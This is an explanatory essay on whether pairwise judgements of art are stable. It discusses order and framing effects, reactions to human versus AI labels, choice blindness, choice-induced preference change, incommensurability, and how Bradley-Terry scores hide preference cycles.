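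Close pairs are common, though. Many votes among Zhu and colleagues' designers were three to two, so a small effect of context could change many results. An even split also doesn't mean everyone is indifferent. With the average paintings that Belchev and colleagues used, about nine in ten people chose the same painting again after control blocks, although some may have remembered their first answer.

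Context could also reverse some of the three results more easily than others. Dividing the winner's odds by 1.9 would reduce A's share against B from 80% to 68% and C's share against A from 70% to 55%, leaving both with a majority. B's share against C would fall from 60% to 44%, reversing that result. If B owed its majority over C to the works that readers saw beforehand, a neutral setting would give the ranking C, A, B and remove the circle. Testing this would require readers to compare B and C again after seeing different poems.

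## Does the wording of the question, or what is said about a work, change the answer?

The wording of a question can change which of two works people prefer, and so can information about the works. These framing effects don't always mean that taste is unstable, because people may be judging different qualities under each wording. For example, a reader can find poem A more moving and poem B better made without contradicting herself.

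### Beauty and artistic merit

*Subjective Ratings of Beauty and Aesthetics* (Hayn-Leichsenring, Lehmann and Redies, 2017) analysed 131 people's ratings of 1,614 Western oil paintings, with about 20 people rating each one. The instructions defined "aesthetics" as a painting's more objective artistic value and "beauty" as the participant's own liking. Classicist paintings scored highest for aesthetics and impressionist ones for beauty. People liked newer paintings slightly more than older ones, but they didn't see more artistic value in them. They also tended to rate portraits higher for aesthetics than for beauty, perhaps because they admired the painting but not the sitter.

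The two ratings had a correlation of 0.77. If both follow a normal curve, about 22% of pairs would be ordered one way by the first question and the opposite way by the second. Some of those reversals would be error, since each average comes from so few people. The rest aren't contradictions, because participants knew they were answering two different questions.

If an experimenter asks only which work is "better", participants have to decide what that means, and they may decide differently from pair to pair. Suppose a reader likes three poems in the order A, B, C, but thinks C has more artistic merit than A. She may choose A over B and B over C by liking, then C over A by merit. These choices form a cycle, even though both of her rankings are transitive. A clearer question would remove the cycle. Asking about liking and merit separately would also remove it, though someone might then have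 to combine the answers.

### Judging two works together or apart

In 1996 the psychologist Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered more for the larger one, $27 against $19. When each person saw only one, the smaller dictionary got higher offers, $24 against $20.

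Hsee's explanation was that some qualities are hard to evaluate alone. Anyone can see that a torn cover is bad, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot. The museum visitor who couldn't tell whether thirty extra coats of lacquer mattered had the same problem. Someone looking at one engraving might notice a stain at once, but not realise how fine the lines are until she sees a coarser engraving beside it.

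The question is the same in both cases, but the second work supplies information that the viewer lacked. Someone who already knows many engravings should therefore be less affected. Ratings and choices agreed closely in Kattner and Gast's experiment, but their participants rated 20 paintings in a row and so could compare each one with others. Side-by-side comparison isn't always the better guide, because a buyer who takes one print home may never again notice the small difference that decided her choice.

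Many Labs 2, a 2018 project in which dozens of laboratories repeated published experiments, confirmed a related finding by Hsee. People who judged only one gift rated a $45 scarf as more generous than a $55 coat, presumably because $45 is a lot for a scarf and $55 is not much for a coat.

### Choosing one or rejecting one

Asking people to reject one of two works, rather than choose one, may affect the result, even though choosing one means rejecting the other. Eldar Shafir reported such an effect in 1993. In one of his problems, people decided a custody case between a parent who was average in every way and a parent with marked strengths and weaknesses. When asked who should get custody, 64% named the second parent, and when asked who should be denied it, 55% named the same parent. These figures add up to 119%, but they would add up to 100% if the answers were consistent.

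Shafir argued that people give more weight to strengths when choosing and to weaknesses when rejecting. If so, a poem with both brilliant and clumsy lines could beat a merely competent poem when judges pick a winner, but lose to it when they choose which poem to eliminate.

Picking the better of two works and eliminating the worse one require the same judgment, so a preference that reversed between the two tasks would be inconsistent. Many Labs 2 also repeated the custody problem and found a small effect in the opposite direction, so the evidence is too weak to predict whether such reversals would occur with works of art.

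### Titles, commentaries and prices

In *Reappraising Abstract Paintings after Exposure to Background Information*, Park, Yun and Jeong (2015) projected eight abstract paintings on a museum wall for 116 people without art training. They saw each painting six times and learned something new about it before every viewing after the first. A control group of 47 people saw the same paintings six times without any information. Both groups rated the paintings on a scale from 1 to 9.

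| New information | Average rating with information | Control group at the same viewing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.11 | 5.16 |
| Artist's name and dates | 5.16 | 5.18 |
| Title, year, materials and size | 5.34 | 5.24 |
| Artist's commentary | 5.69 | 5.27 |
| Critic's commentary | 6.03 | 5.36 |
| Latest auction price | 6.17 | 5.33 |

Ratings rose by 1.06 points among people who received the information and by 0.18 in the control group. They rose most after the commentaries, especially among people who agreed with them. But everyone who received the information got it in the same order, so we can't tell from this experiment what a title or a price would do alone. The control group also took part online instead of in the museum. People who rate a painting again right after reading a commentary may also guess that they are supposed to like it more.

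If two paintings both have a commentary, much of the benefit may cancel out when people choose between them. A commentary on only one could give it a large advantage. Whether this is unfair depends on the question people are asked. It would distort a judgment of how the canvas looks, but people need to know something about the painter's aim to judge how well she achieved it. The review *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks* finds that, among non-experts, such information increases understanding and interest more than pleasantness.

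### Human and AI works without labels

People sometimes prefer AI-made works when they don't know who made them. In *Human perception of art in the age of artificial intelligence* (van Hees, Grootswagers and colleagues, 2025), 127 students chose between the pictures in 50 pairs. Each pair contained a lesser-known painting by a famous artist and a picture in a similar style from DALL·E 2, an older image generator. The students didn't know that AI had made any of the pictures. They chose the AI-made picture more often than chance, by about half the standard deviation between students (d = 0.48). The researchers selected both kinds of picture by hand, so the result doesn't show that people prefer AI art in general.

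Even without labels, people may guess who made a work. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed an online test in which a blog's readers judged whether humans or AI had made each of 50 pictures. Of the 9,152 who named a favourite and judged its origin, 77% thought a human had made it. Only 55% of the other readers thought the same pictures were made by humans. The difference was about the same for AI-made favourites as for human-made ones.

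AI-made pictures were 56% of the favourites, slightly more than their 52% share of all the pictures. Even among the readers with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% had an AI-made favourite, and 80% of those readers believed that a human had made it.

Chen and colleagues can't tell whether people liked a picture more because they thought a human had made it, or thought a human had made it because they liked it. If the first is right, hiding the labels doesn't fully remove the effect of authorship, because viewers still guess who made each picture. This probably mattered little in the experiment by van Hees and colleagues, where the AI pictures that students preferred most strongly tended to be the ones that a separate group found easiest to identify as AI-made (r = 0.42). If the students had been favouring pictures they guessed were human-made, one would expect them to prefer the easily identified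 AI pictures less.

### What a label adds

*Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (2025), a meta-analysis, found that knowing AI was used had small negative effects on sensory and emotional responses to art and a moderate negative effect on judgments of its meaning. Results varied widely between studies. Three recent papers show how much the effect can depend on the label and the task. All figures below are from seven-point scales.

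| Works | Human label | How people saw the labels | Advantage of the human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten poems (Chen and colleagues) | A named poet | Each person saw only human or only AI labels | 0.81 |
| One very short story (Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*) | "J. Taylor", a writer of short fiction | Each person saw one label or none | 0.20 |
| 40 AI-made paintings (Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Where does the bias begin?*) | "Human-created" | Both labels side by side | 0.42 |
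| 30 AI-made paintings, hurried viewing (Wang and colleagues) | "Human" | Both labels, one painting at a time | 0.11 |
| The same 30, reflective viewing (Wang and colleagues) | "Human" | Both labels, one painting at a time | 0.45 |

The poems come from an experiment by Porter and Machery, which Chen and colleagues reanalysed. A third group in that experiment saw no labels and rated the AI-written poems higher (5.30) than those by poets such as Shakespeare and Dickinson (4.18). People can therefore prefer AI-written poems when they don't know who wrote them, and still give lower ratings to poems labelled as AI-written.

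Todasco and Cesare found no reliable effect of the label among 254 readers. Their averages and standard deviations imply a 95% interval of about −0.2 to 0.6 for the advantage of the human label, so the true effect could be as large as the one for the side-by-side paintings, but probably not as large as the one for the poems. The difference from the poems may be because the unknown J. Taylor has less prestige than Shakespeare. The labels did change how long readers thought the story had taken to write. They typically estimated 148 minutes when it had the human label and 6 minutes when it had the AI label.

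In the hurried condition, participants had to remember a four-digit number and saw each painting for half a second. In the reflective condition, they looked for at least five seconds. Wang and colleagues conclude that the bias arises mainly during reflection. But the hurried group was also told to rate "visual appeal" from a first impression, while the reflective group was told to consider "the intended creative meaning". A painting's maker matters much more to its intended meaning than to its visual appeal, so the larger gap in the reflective condition may be partly due to the different instructions.

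In a third experiment, Wang and colleagues added a gallery-style description of about 30 words to each painting. The descriptions didn't mention the artist, but they narrowed the gap between paintings labelled as human and AI work. The researchers' analysis suggests that they did so by making the paintings more interesting, not more pleasant.

### Labels in pairwise comparisons

Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, tested how labels affect choices. They used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which tells one trivial story in 99 ways, and had the AI model GPT-4 write its own versions of 30 of them. Then 556 participants and 13 AI models chose which of two texts better matched a given style, such as Cockney or science fiction. They were therefore judging skill at a set task, not how much they liked the texts.

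| Labels | People chose the AI text | AI models chose the AI text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

The label for human authorship included Queneau's name, so the participants may have responded to his fame as well as to human authorship. The AI models showed a similar bias when the labels were just "Human-authored" and "AI-authored".

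In one task, anyone could check the answer because the texts were supposed to avoid the letter e. GPT-4's version contained it nine times. The AI models chose that version in 29% of trials when the labels were correct and 64% when the labels were swapped. Labels can't change the letter count, so they must have distorted the models' judgment. People chose the faulty version less often when it had the human label (18% against 39%), but there were only about 30 people in each group.

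If a label multiplies a work's odds by the same amount in every pairing, it only raises or lowers that work's Bradley-Terry score. Unlike an order effect, it can't create a circle among preferences that fit the model.

A label can, however, hide a circle. Swapping both labels multiplied the AI models' odds of choosing a text by about 4.2, so changing one label should multiply them by about 2.05. Suppose the three poems' probabilities describe such a model's choices when all three poems have human labels. If poem B then gets an AI label, A's share against B rises from 80% to 89%, B's share against C falls from 60% to 42%, and C still beats A 70% of the time. The majorities now rank the poems C, A, B. But the odds that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A still multiply to 14, while the Bradley-Terry model requires a product of 1. For human readers, changing one label multiplies the odds by only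 about 1.3, so B would still beat C 53% of the time and the circle would remain.

### Explaining a preference

In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (Wilson, Lisle and colleagues, 1993), students evaluated two types of poster and chose one to take home. According to Mind Hacks' *when giving reasons leads to worse decisions* (2013), two posters showed paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, including cats with funny captions. Half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the other half explained their choice of degree subject.

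According to The Dish's *How Do We Know What We Want?* (2013), 64% of the students who had given reasons for their opinions of the posters took an art poster, compared with 95% of those who had not. Giving reasons therefore changed the choice of roughly three in ten students and cut the odds of taking an art poster by a factor of more than ten. This effect was much larger than the one Belchev and colleagues produced by showing other paintings.

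Wilson and colleagues suggest that people who look for reasons focus on qualities that are easy to put into words. It may be easier to explain why a caption is funny than why Monet's water lilies are appealing. A student who gives reasons might then choose the poster she can best defend instead of the one she most wants.

Three weeks later, the students who had given reasons were less satisfied with their posters than those who had not. This suggests that giving reasons disturbed their judgment, since they should have been at least as satisfied if explaining had helped them discover what they really liked. But people may also tire of humorous posters faster than posters of flowers, whether or not they give reasons for choosing them. Only about 5% of the students who gave no reasons took a humorous poster, too few for a useful comparison.

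In an earlier study, *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) found that students who analysed their reasons agreed less with experts about strawberry jams than students who didn't. This is weaker evidence that analysing reasons disturbs taste, because experts may judge a jam's quality while students say which they enjoy. Wilson worked on both studies, so the later one is not an independent replication.

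Experimenters who ask for reasons may therefore change the preferences they want to explain. Hübner and Goodarzi's participants, for example, might have ranked the spirals differently if they hadn't had to justify each choice.

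## Is there a settled taste beneath the answers, or does choosing create it?

People have lasting tastes, but those tastes don't settle every comparison. When someone ranks the same eight pictures twice, two weeks apart, about a quarter of the pairs change order. Choosing a work also tends to make people like it a little more, so an early answer can create part of the preference measured later.

### How well do people agree with themselves?

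Pugach, Leder and Graham (2017), in *How Stable Are Human Aesthetic Preferences Across the Lifespan?*, asked 76 people to rank four sets of eight pictures from least to most favourite. The sets contained landscape paintings, photographs of the same places, painted portraits and photographs of the same sitters. Two weeks later, everyone ranked the same pictures again, without having known that they would.

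| Age | People | Average change per picture, in places |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 2.06 |
| 7 to 9 | 9 | 1.20 |
| 11 to 16 | 11 | 1.32 |
| 20 to 22 | 16 | 1.07 |
| 30 and over | 12 | 1.21 |
| Older adults (average age 74) | 15 | 1.69 |
| Random rankings | | 2.63 |

Pugach and colleagues conclude that taste is most stable in early to middle adulthood, but their groups were so small that a plateau from about age seven fits the data just as well. The youngest children and the oldest adults were clearly less consistent, though the oldest group lived in Austria and the others in the United States.

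Across all ages, pictures moved an average of 1.44 places between the two sessions. With eight pictures, that means at least a fifth of the pairs, and probably about a quarter, changed order. Pugach and colleagues also report an average rank correlation of only 0.27 between the sessions, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. The two figures are hard to reconcile, because a shift of 1.44 places would normally go with a correlation of 0.6 to 0.7. That range is closer to the results of earlier studies they cite, which found 0.74 for ratings of faces a week apart and 0.6 to 0.7 for preferences between simple shapes about five months apart.

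Some of this consistency could come from people remembering their first answers. But Pugach and colleagues also describe research on people with Alzheimer's disease, who ranked most kinds of picture about as consistently as healthy people of the same age, even though they remembered the pictures much less well. Something other than memory of the first session must have guided their second ranking.

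Tastes can change in two weeks, so Pombo and colleagues measured how much ratings vary within a single session. Fifty people rated the beauty of 75 varied pictures on a slider from 1 to 7, then rated them all again. The difference between a person's two ratings of a picture had a standard deviation of 0.91 points. If the two ratings vary equally and independently, each has a standard deviation of about 0.64.

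Thurstone's law converts this into an error rate for pairs. The noise in the difference between two pictures' ratings is √(0.64² + 0.64²), which is 0.91 again. If a viewer typically finds one picture a full point more beautiful than another, her ratings will put them in the wrong order about 14% of the time. If the difference is half a point, the error rate is about 29%.

Ratings of similar pictures varied more. The standard deviation of the difference was 1.31 for photographs of sunsets, and between 1.13 and 1.20 for shots of one model in one outfit. People may be just as sure about sunsets but stretch the scale when every picture is one, so that a small difference in liking takes up more of the slider.

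To find out how much people relied on memory, Pombo and colleagues gave every picture a first name, such as Brooke or Fred, and later asked people to rate the pictures from the names alone. They assumed that a repeated rating combines a remembered rating with a fresh impression, and that people give more weight to whichever is more precise:

1/σ_R² = 1/σ_I² + 1/σ_M²

The standard deviation was 0.91 for repeated ratings (σ_R) and 2.23 for ratings from memory (σ_M). These values give a standard deviation of 1.00 for fresh impressions (σ_I), so memory made the ratings look only slightly more consistent than they were. Memory mattered far more when people rated a single picture and then rated it again. The standard deviation was then 0.24, compared with an estimated 0.52 without memory.

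However, Pombo and colleagues may underestimate the part memory plays, because an arbitrary name is a poor reminder. They counted only the trials in which people could later match the name to the picture, but seeing the picture may still bring back an earlier rating that the name doesn't.

### Does choosing a work make people like it more?

In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm introduced the free-choice experiment. A person rates several items, chooses between two that she rated about equally, and then rates everything again. Typically, her rating of the chosen item goes up and her rating of the rejected one goes down. Psychologists usually explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting thoughts. Someone who has turned down a good print can ease that discomfort by deciding that the print wasn't so good.

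Chen and Risen's *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) showed that the same result can appear when nobody's liking changes. Suppose a viewer's settled liking is 6.5 for print A and 7.5 for print B, but her ratings vary a little and she happens to give both a 7. When offered the two, she takes B three times out of four. When she rates them again, her ratings average 6.5 and 7.5, as they would have without the choice. On average, the chosen print therefore gains one point relative to the rejected print if she took B, and loses one point if she took A. Across many such viewers, the average gain for the chosen print is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 points.

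The choice only helped the researcher guess which of the first ratings were too high and which too low; it didn't cause the change in ratings. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated people with fixed preferences and found that this false effect was larger after close choices than after easy ones. Dissonance theory predicts the same pattern, so decades of results that seemed to confirm the theory could have come partly from the false effect.

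To address this, Chen and Risen varied the order of the tasks. Some participants ranked 15 art prints, chose between the prints they had ranked 7th and 9th, and ranked all 15 again. Others ranked the prints twice before making that choice. Their choice can't have influenced their rankings, so any change in favour of the chosen print is an artefact. The table shows how many places the chosen print rose plus how many the rejected one fell.

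| Experiment | People | Choice between the two rankings | Choice after both rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 12 chosen posters as a gift | 80 | 2.20 | 1.75 |
| The chosen poster as a certain gift | 100 | 1.94 | 0.94 |

Most of the apparent effect in the first experiment, and about half of it in the second, therefore occurred without any influence from the choice. The remaining difference in the second experiment is one place (95% interval about 0 to 2). These results are too imprecise to show whether choosing changes liking.

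In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, Alós-Ferrer and Shi found that the theorem Chen and Risen used to support their argument is incorrect as stated, although a version holds in a particular case. The experiments don't depend on the theorem and show the artefact directly.

Later researchers used designs that avoid the problem. In one that Izuma and Murayama describe, people thought they were choosing between two holiday destinations that flashed up for two thousandths of a second, but the screen had shown only meaningless letters. Their choices couldn't reflect any preference, yet their liking for the destinations they believed they had chosen increased afterwards. It didn't change when a computer made the choice.

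*Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 studies that used such designs, with 2,191 participants in total. The average effect was 0.40 standard deviations (95% interval 0.32 to 0.49), with no sign that publication bias explained it. An earlier review of uncorrected studies had reported 0.61. The inconclusive difference in Chen and Risen's second experiment works out at 0.38 standard deviations, about the size one would now expect.

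The effect may not extend to every kind of choice. *Does Choice Change Preferences?* (2021) reports a large preregistered experiment on risky options that found no such effect. The effect seems more likely with art, because a viewer can always find something new to admire in a painting, while a gamble's odds and prizes are fixed. This is a guess, since the two kinds of study also differ in other ways.

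Ratings that people give immediately after a choice are a poor check on it. In *Looking Time Predicts Choice but Not Aesthetic Value* (Isham and Geng, 2013), 20 people chose the more pleasing of two black-and-white patterns in 63 pairs and then rated both. They also rated every pattern on separate trials without a choice. On average, about 17 of a person's 63 choices went against their separate ratings, and those ratings were tied in another 14 pairs. A pattern rated one point higher in the separate ratings had only about a 59% chance of being chosen. In the ratings that followed a choice, however, the chosen pattern almost always scored higher. People may have rated it higher to avoid contradicting themselves, without liking it any more than before.

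### Defending a choice that someone else made

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed people two photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. On some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. Most of the time people didn't notice, and they explained why they preferred a face they had just turned down. The researchers named this choice blindness.

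A later experiment tested whether the swap changes what people choose next. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2013), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 40 people 15 pairs of faces and swapped the photographs in three of them. Participants gave their reasons, then rated both faces on a ten-point scale. They then chose again from all 15 pairs, with no swaps, and finally rated the faces one at a time on the same scale.

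| | Normal pairs | Swapped pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the same face the second time | 93% | 57% |
| Lead of the originally chosen face in the first ratings | 1.49 points | −0.35 points |
| Lead of the originally chosen face in the final ratings | 1.2 points | 0.2 points |

These figures include the third of swaps that people noticed or later said they had suspected. When people hadn't noticed the swap, they repeated their original choice only 44% of the time, but that figure is less reliable because someone with a weak preference may be more likely both to miss a swap and to change her mind. The comparison in the table avoids both this problem and Chen and Risen's artefact because the experimenters decided at random which pairs to swap.

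The swap reduced the odds of repeating a choice from about 14:1 to about 1.3:1. Belchev and colleagues changed the odds much less by showing people other paintings. But besides creating a false belief about a choice, the card trick led people to hold the rejected photograph, argue in its favour and rate it before the other one, any of which could have made them like it more. Some may also have repeated the choice they thought they remembered, as memory seemed to matter in Belchev and colleagues' experiment too. That explains the final ratings less easily, since people then saw one face at a time.

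Choice blindness also occurs with abstract patterns. Johansson, Hall and Sikstrom found that people seldom noticed when these were swapped, and often remembered the swapped choice as their own. People can also make the opposite mistake. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) report that people confidently rejected an outcome they had wanted when they reached it through an incorrect action, and that this too changed their later preferences.

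Consistent answers to a repeated question therefore don't prove that the preference existed before the question was first asked. Suppose a reader has no preference among three poems and her guesses happen to form a circle. If she later has a 93% chance of repeating each answer, the rate for normal pairs of faces, the same circle will recur 81% of the time. A recurring circle is unlikely to be a slip of the finger, but the first round of questions could still have created it.

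### A hidden liking, observed with noise

On Thurstone's account, a viewer who slightly prefers one of two works will choose it slightly more than half the time, so enough independent answers will reveal the preference. Asking repeatedly should not change it.

The stability of rankings over two weeks supports part of this account. If people chose afresh each time with nothing to guide them, their rankings would have differed as much as random ones do. The account also explains why close pairs change order more often than distant ones.

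The difficulty is its assumption that liking is stable. *Does Choice Change Preferences?* points out that researchers who use choices to estimate preferences usually make this assumption and rarely discuss it. The corrected free-choice experiments show that liking changes slightly after a choice, and it changed more in the experiments with swapped photographs.

Chen and Risen's first experiment also contains a small test of whether liking changes without a choice. Forty people ranked the prints twice before choosing between those they had first ranked 7th and 9th. If their answers reflected only a fixed liking and random noise, the first ranking should have helped predict the choice even after accounting for the second. Chen and Risen concluded that it did, but their figures suggest otherwise. The choice matched the second ranking for 28 of the 31 people whose rankings put the two prints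 in the same order, and for 8 of the 9 whose rankings conflicted. If the first ranking had helped predict the choice, the match rate should have been much lower in the conflicting group. Nine people are too few to settle the matter, but the pattern looks more like liking that had shifted, or people remembering their latest ranking, than fresh noise around a fixed value.

A modest change to Thurstone's account would accommodate these results. A work's value to a viewer could last for weeks and still shift slightly each time she chooses or rejects it. These shifts would rarely change the order of works whose values are far apart, but when the values are close, the first few choices could decide which work ranks higher.

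### Preferences made when someone asks

In a 1995 essay, the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often construct their preferences in the course of answering. His main evidence was a reversal that he and Sarah Lichtenstein had found with gambles. Many people choose a likely small prize over an unlikely large one, but then ask a higher price for the unlikely one when selling. Choosing draws attention to the odds and pricing to the money, so people's answers depend partly on the question, not just on a value they already had.

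Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec argued that constructed preferences can still look orderly, which they called "coherent arbitrariness". In an experiment published in 2003, students wrote down the last two digits of their social security number as a price, said whether they would pay that much for various goods, and then stated the most they would pay. Students with high numbers offered much more than students with low ones, but nearly everyone offered more for the better of two bottles of wine. Later researchers found much weaker effects from arbitrary numbers, so the size of the original effect is doubtful.

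In a later experiment, they asked some students whether they would pay $2 to hear Ariely read poetry, and others whether they would listen if he paid them $2. The students then learned that the reading would be free. Of those who had considered paying, 35% wanted to come, compared with 8% of those who had considered being paid. The students had apparently inferred from the first question whether the reading would be enjoyable.

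For close works, this view predicts that incidental details will influence the first answer and that later answers will follow it. The results with swapped photographs fit the second part of the prediction well. *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* suggests this could happen because people work out what they like partly by looking back at what they chose. A viewer who remembers picking a portrait may conclude that she likes portraits.

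Some preferences exist before anyone asks about them, so choosing can't create all of taste. People with Alzheimer's disease could hardly have reproduced their rankings by recalling earlier answers and matching them. Even in the wine example, the order of the two bottles wasn't arbitrary, although the price was. Coherent arbitrariness therefore casts more doubt on scores and prices than on comparisons, except when the works are so close that neither has a clear advantage to guide the first choice.

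### Correcting the errors

Some economists accept that choices depend on order and context but treat this dependence as error. They try to work out what a person would choose with full information, complete attention and no lapses of self-control. The philosopher Daniel Hausman called this "purifying" preferences. For pairwise comparisons, this would mean removing the effects of position, neighbouring works and misleading labels, and treating what remains as the viewer's true taste.

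Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden objected in 2016 that this approach assumes a perfectly rational person trapped inside the real one. In a cafeteria, for example, customers may take cake when it is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is there. A customer who reasons flawlessly might still want cake more when it is in front of her. Since her reasoning has no errors, correcting it can't show which of her two choices is the true one.

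The same objection applies to Hellström's jingles, since neither order of hearing two tunes is obviously correct. Averaging the results from both orders treats the tunes equally, but it doesn't show that the listener had the average preference all along.

If purification is right, answers should converge as people pay more attention, learn more and think harder. The little evidence available gives this limited support. Tousignant and Bodner's warning didn't remove contrast effects, and giving reasons seemed to disturb rather than improve the judgment of students in Wilson and colleagues' study. More information should help a viewer who lacks a basis for judging some quality, but it can't correct an influence that doesn't come from ignorance.

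### Works that are neither better, worse nor equal

Two works may also be hard to compare because neither is better and they aren't equal. The philosopher Joseph Raz defended this possibility in the 1980s, and the usual argument for it relies on a small improvement. Suppose a reader has studied a sonnet and a long elegy and judges that neither is better. The poet then replaces a weak rhyme in the sonnet.

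1. The new sonnet is better than the old one.
2. The new sonnet still isn't better than the elegy.
3. If the old sonnet and the elegy had been exactly equal, anything better than the old sonnet would also be better than the elegy.
4. So the old sonnet and the elegy were not equal.

Adding a dollar to one trip did not settle the choice between Paris and Rome for Birnbaum's traveller. Raz concluded that such options are incomparable, while Ruth Chang argued that they are comparable but "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

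Chang argues that Mozart and Michelangelo can be compared for creativity. Mozart is clearly more creative than a hopeless painter, whom she names Talentlessi, and a series of slightly better painters could lead from Talentlessi to Michelangelo. It would be strange if one small improvement made a painter impossible to compare with Mozart. The weakness is that similar reasoning can lead to absurd conclusions, such as that removing one grain at a time never turns a heap of sand into something else.

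Others reject the first step of the small-improvement argument. The reader may simply not know whether the sonnet or the elegy is better, or "better" may be too vague to settle the question, as the philosopher John Broome has argued. In either case, her inability to rank them doesn't show that a fourth relation exists.

Forced choices can't distinguish parity from noise, because Thurstone's law produces the same pattern even when every poem has a single value. Suppose a reader's impression of each poem has a standard deviation of 1 and the new rhyme adds 0.1 to the sonnet's value. The old and new sonnets are almost identical, so her impressions of them rise and fall together, with a correlation of, say, 0.995. The noise in comparing them is then √(2 − 2 × 0.995) = 0.1, and the new sonnet wins 84% of the time. Her impressions of the sonnet and the elegy vary independently, so the noise in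 that comparison is √2, or about 1.41. If the old sonnet and the elegy were equal in value, the new sonnet would beat the elegy only 53% of the time.

Parity explains how forced choices could form a circle without error. A reader who must answer may pick the old sonnet over the elegy and the elegy over the new sonnet, and she will certainly prefer the new sonnet to the old one. If she tosses a coin whenever two works are on a par, her choices will form this circle a quarter of the time. She hasn't contradicted herself, because she never judged the elegy better or worse than either sonnet. The experimenter allowed no other answer, and so counted two arbitrary picks as preferences.

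The noise and parity explanations make more distinct predictions when people can decline to choose. If noise is the problem, a reader who rereads both poems many times should become better at telling which is better, and an exact tie should be rare. If the poems are on a par, she should go on declining to rank them, even after one is noticeably improved. Hellström let his listeners say that they couldn't decide, but he didn't improve any of the jingles to see whether they still couldn't. An experimenter could test this by offering that answer, improving one work in steps, and recording how large the improvement must be before people who know both works well call the improved one better.

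## What does Bradley-Terry scoring recover, and what does it throw away?

Bradley-Terry scores recover how often each work wins, adjusted for the strength of its opponents. They lose any cycles, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, because reversing a cycle doesn't change how often each work wins. If readers' preferences form a strong cycle, the scores still rank the works, but which work comes first can depend on which pairs were compared or how the scores were calculated.

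### Matching the number of wins

Researchers usually fit the model by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the scores that make the observed answers as probable as possible. Suppose a poem has probability p of winning a comparison at its current score. Raising the score slightly increases the logarithm of the probability of a win at a rate of 1 − p, and reduces the logarithm of the probability of a loss at a rate of p. Over all the poem's comparisons, the logarithm of the likelihood therefore changes at the rate

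observed wins − expected wins

If a poem has won more often than its Bradley-Terry score predicts, raising the score improves the fit, and if it has won less often, lowering the score does. At the best-fitting scores, every poem's expected number of wins equals its observed number. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, call this the retrodictive criterion. A poem that never loses has no finite best score, because raising its score always improves the fit.

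If readers compare every pair equally often, ranking works by Bradley-Terry score gives the same order as ranking them by wins. The higher-scoring of two works has a better chance against every third work and a better than even chance against the other. It therefore has more expected wins, and also more actual wins, because the fitted model makes the two equal. The scores add information to the win counts when the comparisons are uneven. Two poems that each win half their comparisons get different scores if one faced stronger opponents.

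### Fitting the three poems

Readers prefer poem A to poem B 80% of the time, B to poem C 60% and C to A 70%. If they compare each pair once, A wins an average of 0.8 times against B and 0.3 times against C, a total of 1.1. B's total is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, and C's is 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1. A and C therefore tie, and B comes last, although most readers prefer B to C.

Strengths of 1.5 for A, 1 for B and 1.5 for C match these totals:

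| Preference | Actual | Bradley-Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 80% | 60% |
| B over C | 60% | 40% |
| C over A | 70% | 50% |

Every prediction is 20 percentage points too low. The errors are equal because any probabilities with these win totals must have the form 0.8 − t, 0.6 − t and 0.7 − t. Lowering all three by the same amount leaves the totals unchanged, since each poem loses as many wins against one opponent as it gains against the other. The value of t is 0 for the readers' actual preferences and 0.2 for the model's predictions.

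At t = 0.4, every majority in the cycle is reversed. Readers prefer B to A 60% of the time, C to B 80% and A to C 70%. But each poem has the same number of wins as before, so the Bradley-Terry scores don't change.

The model gives t = 0.2 because, as Hamilton and colleagues explain, it selects the probabilities with the highest entropy, a measure of uncertainty, from all those that match the win totals. Roughly speaking, this means assuming no more about the preferences than the win totals require. Hamilton and colleagues also describe a 1963 result by Bühlmann and Huber that the Bradley-Terry model must hold if the win totals contain everything the answers can reveal about the works' strengths. Using the model therefore means accepting that, once we know which opponents a work faced and how many it beat, it doesn't matter which ones it beat.

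### How the choice of pairs and works can decide the ranking

An experimenter with 100 works would need 4,950 comparisons to cover every pair once, so many experiments leave pairs out. With the three poems, leaving out any one pair removes the evidence of a circle. Two differences in score can match any two proportions, so the model then fits perfectly:

| Pair left out | Ranking | Prediction for the missing pair | Actual |
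|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | A, B, C | A over C, 86% | 30% |
| A and B | B, C, A | B over A, 78% | 20% |
| B and C | C, A, B | C over B, 90% | 40% |

Each poem comes first in one design and last in another, so the experimenter's choice of pairs determines the ranking. The answers would give her no reason to suspect this.

She can also change the ranking by asking about some pairs more often than others. Suppose readers compare A with B 100 times and B with C 100 times, but C with A only 50 times. A wins 95 of its 150 comparisons, B wins 80 of 200, and C wins 75 of 150. The fitted probabilities are about 65% for A over B, 55% for C over B and 60% for A over C. A is now ahead of C, even though C won 35 of their 50 comparisons. If readers instead compare C with A 200 times, C moves ahead, with a fitted probability of 58% for C over A.

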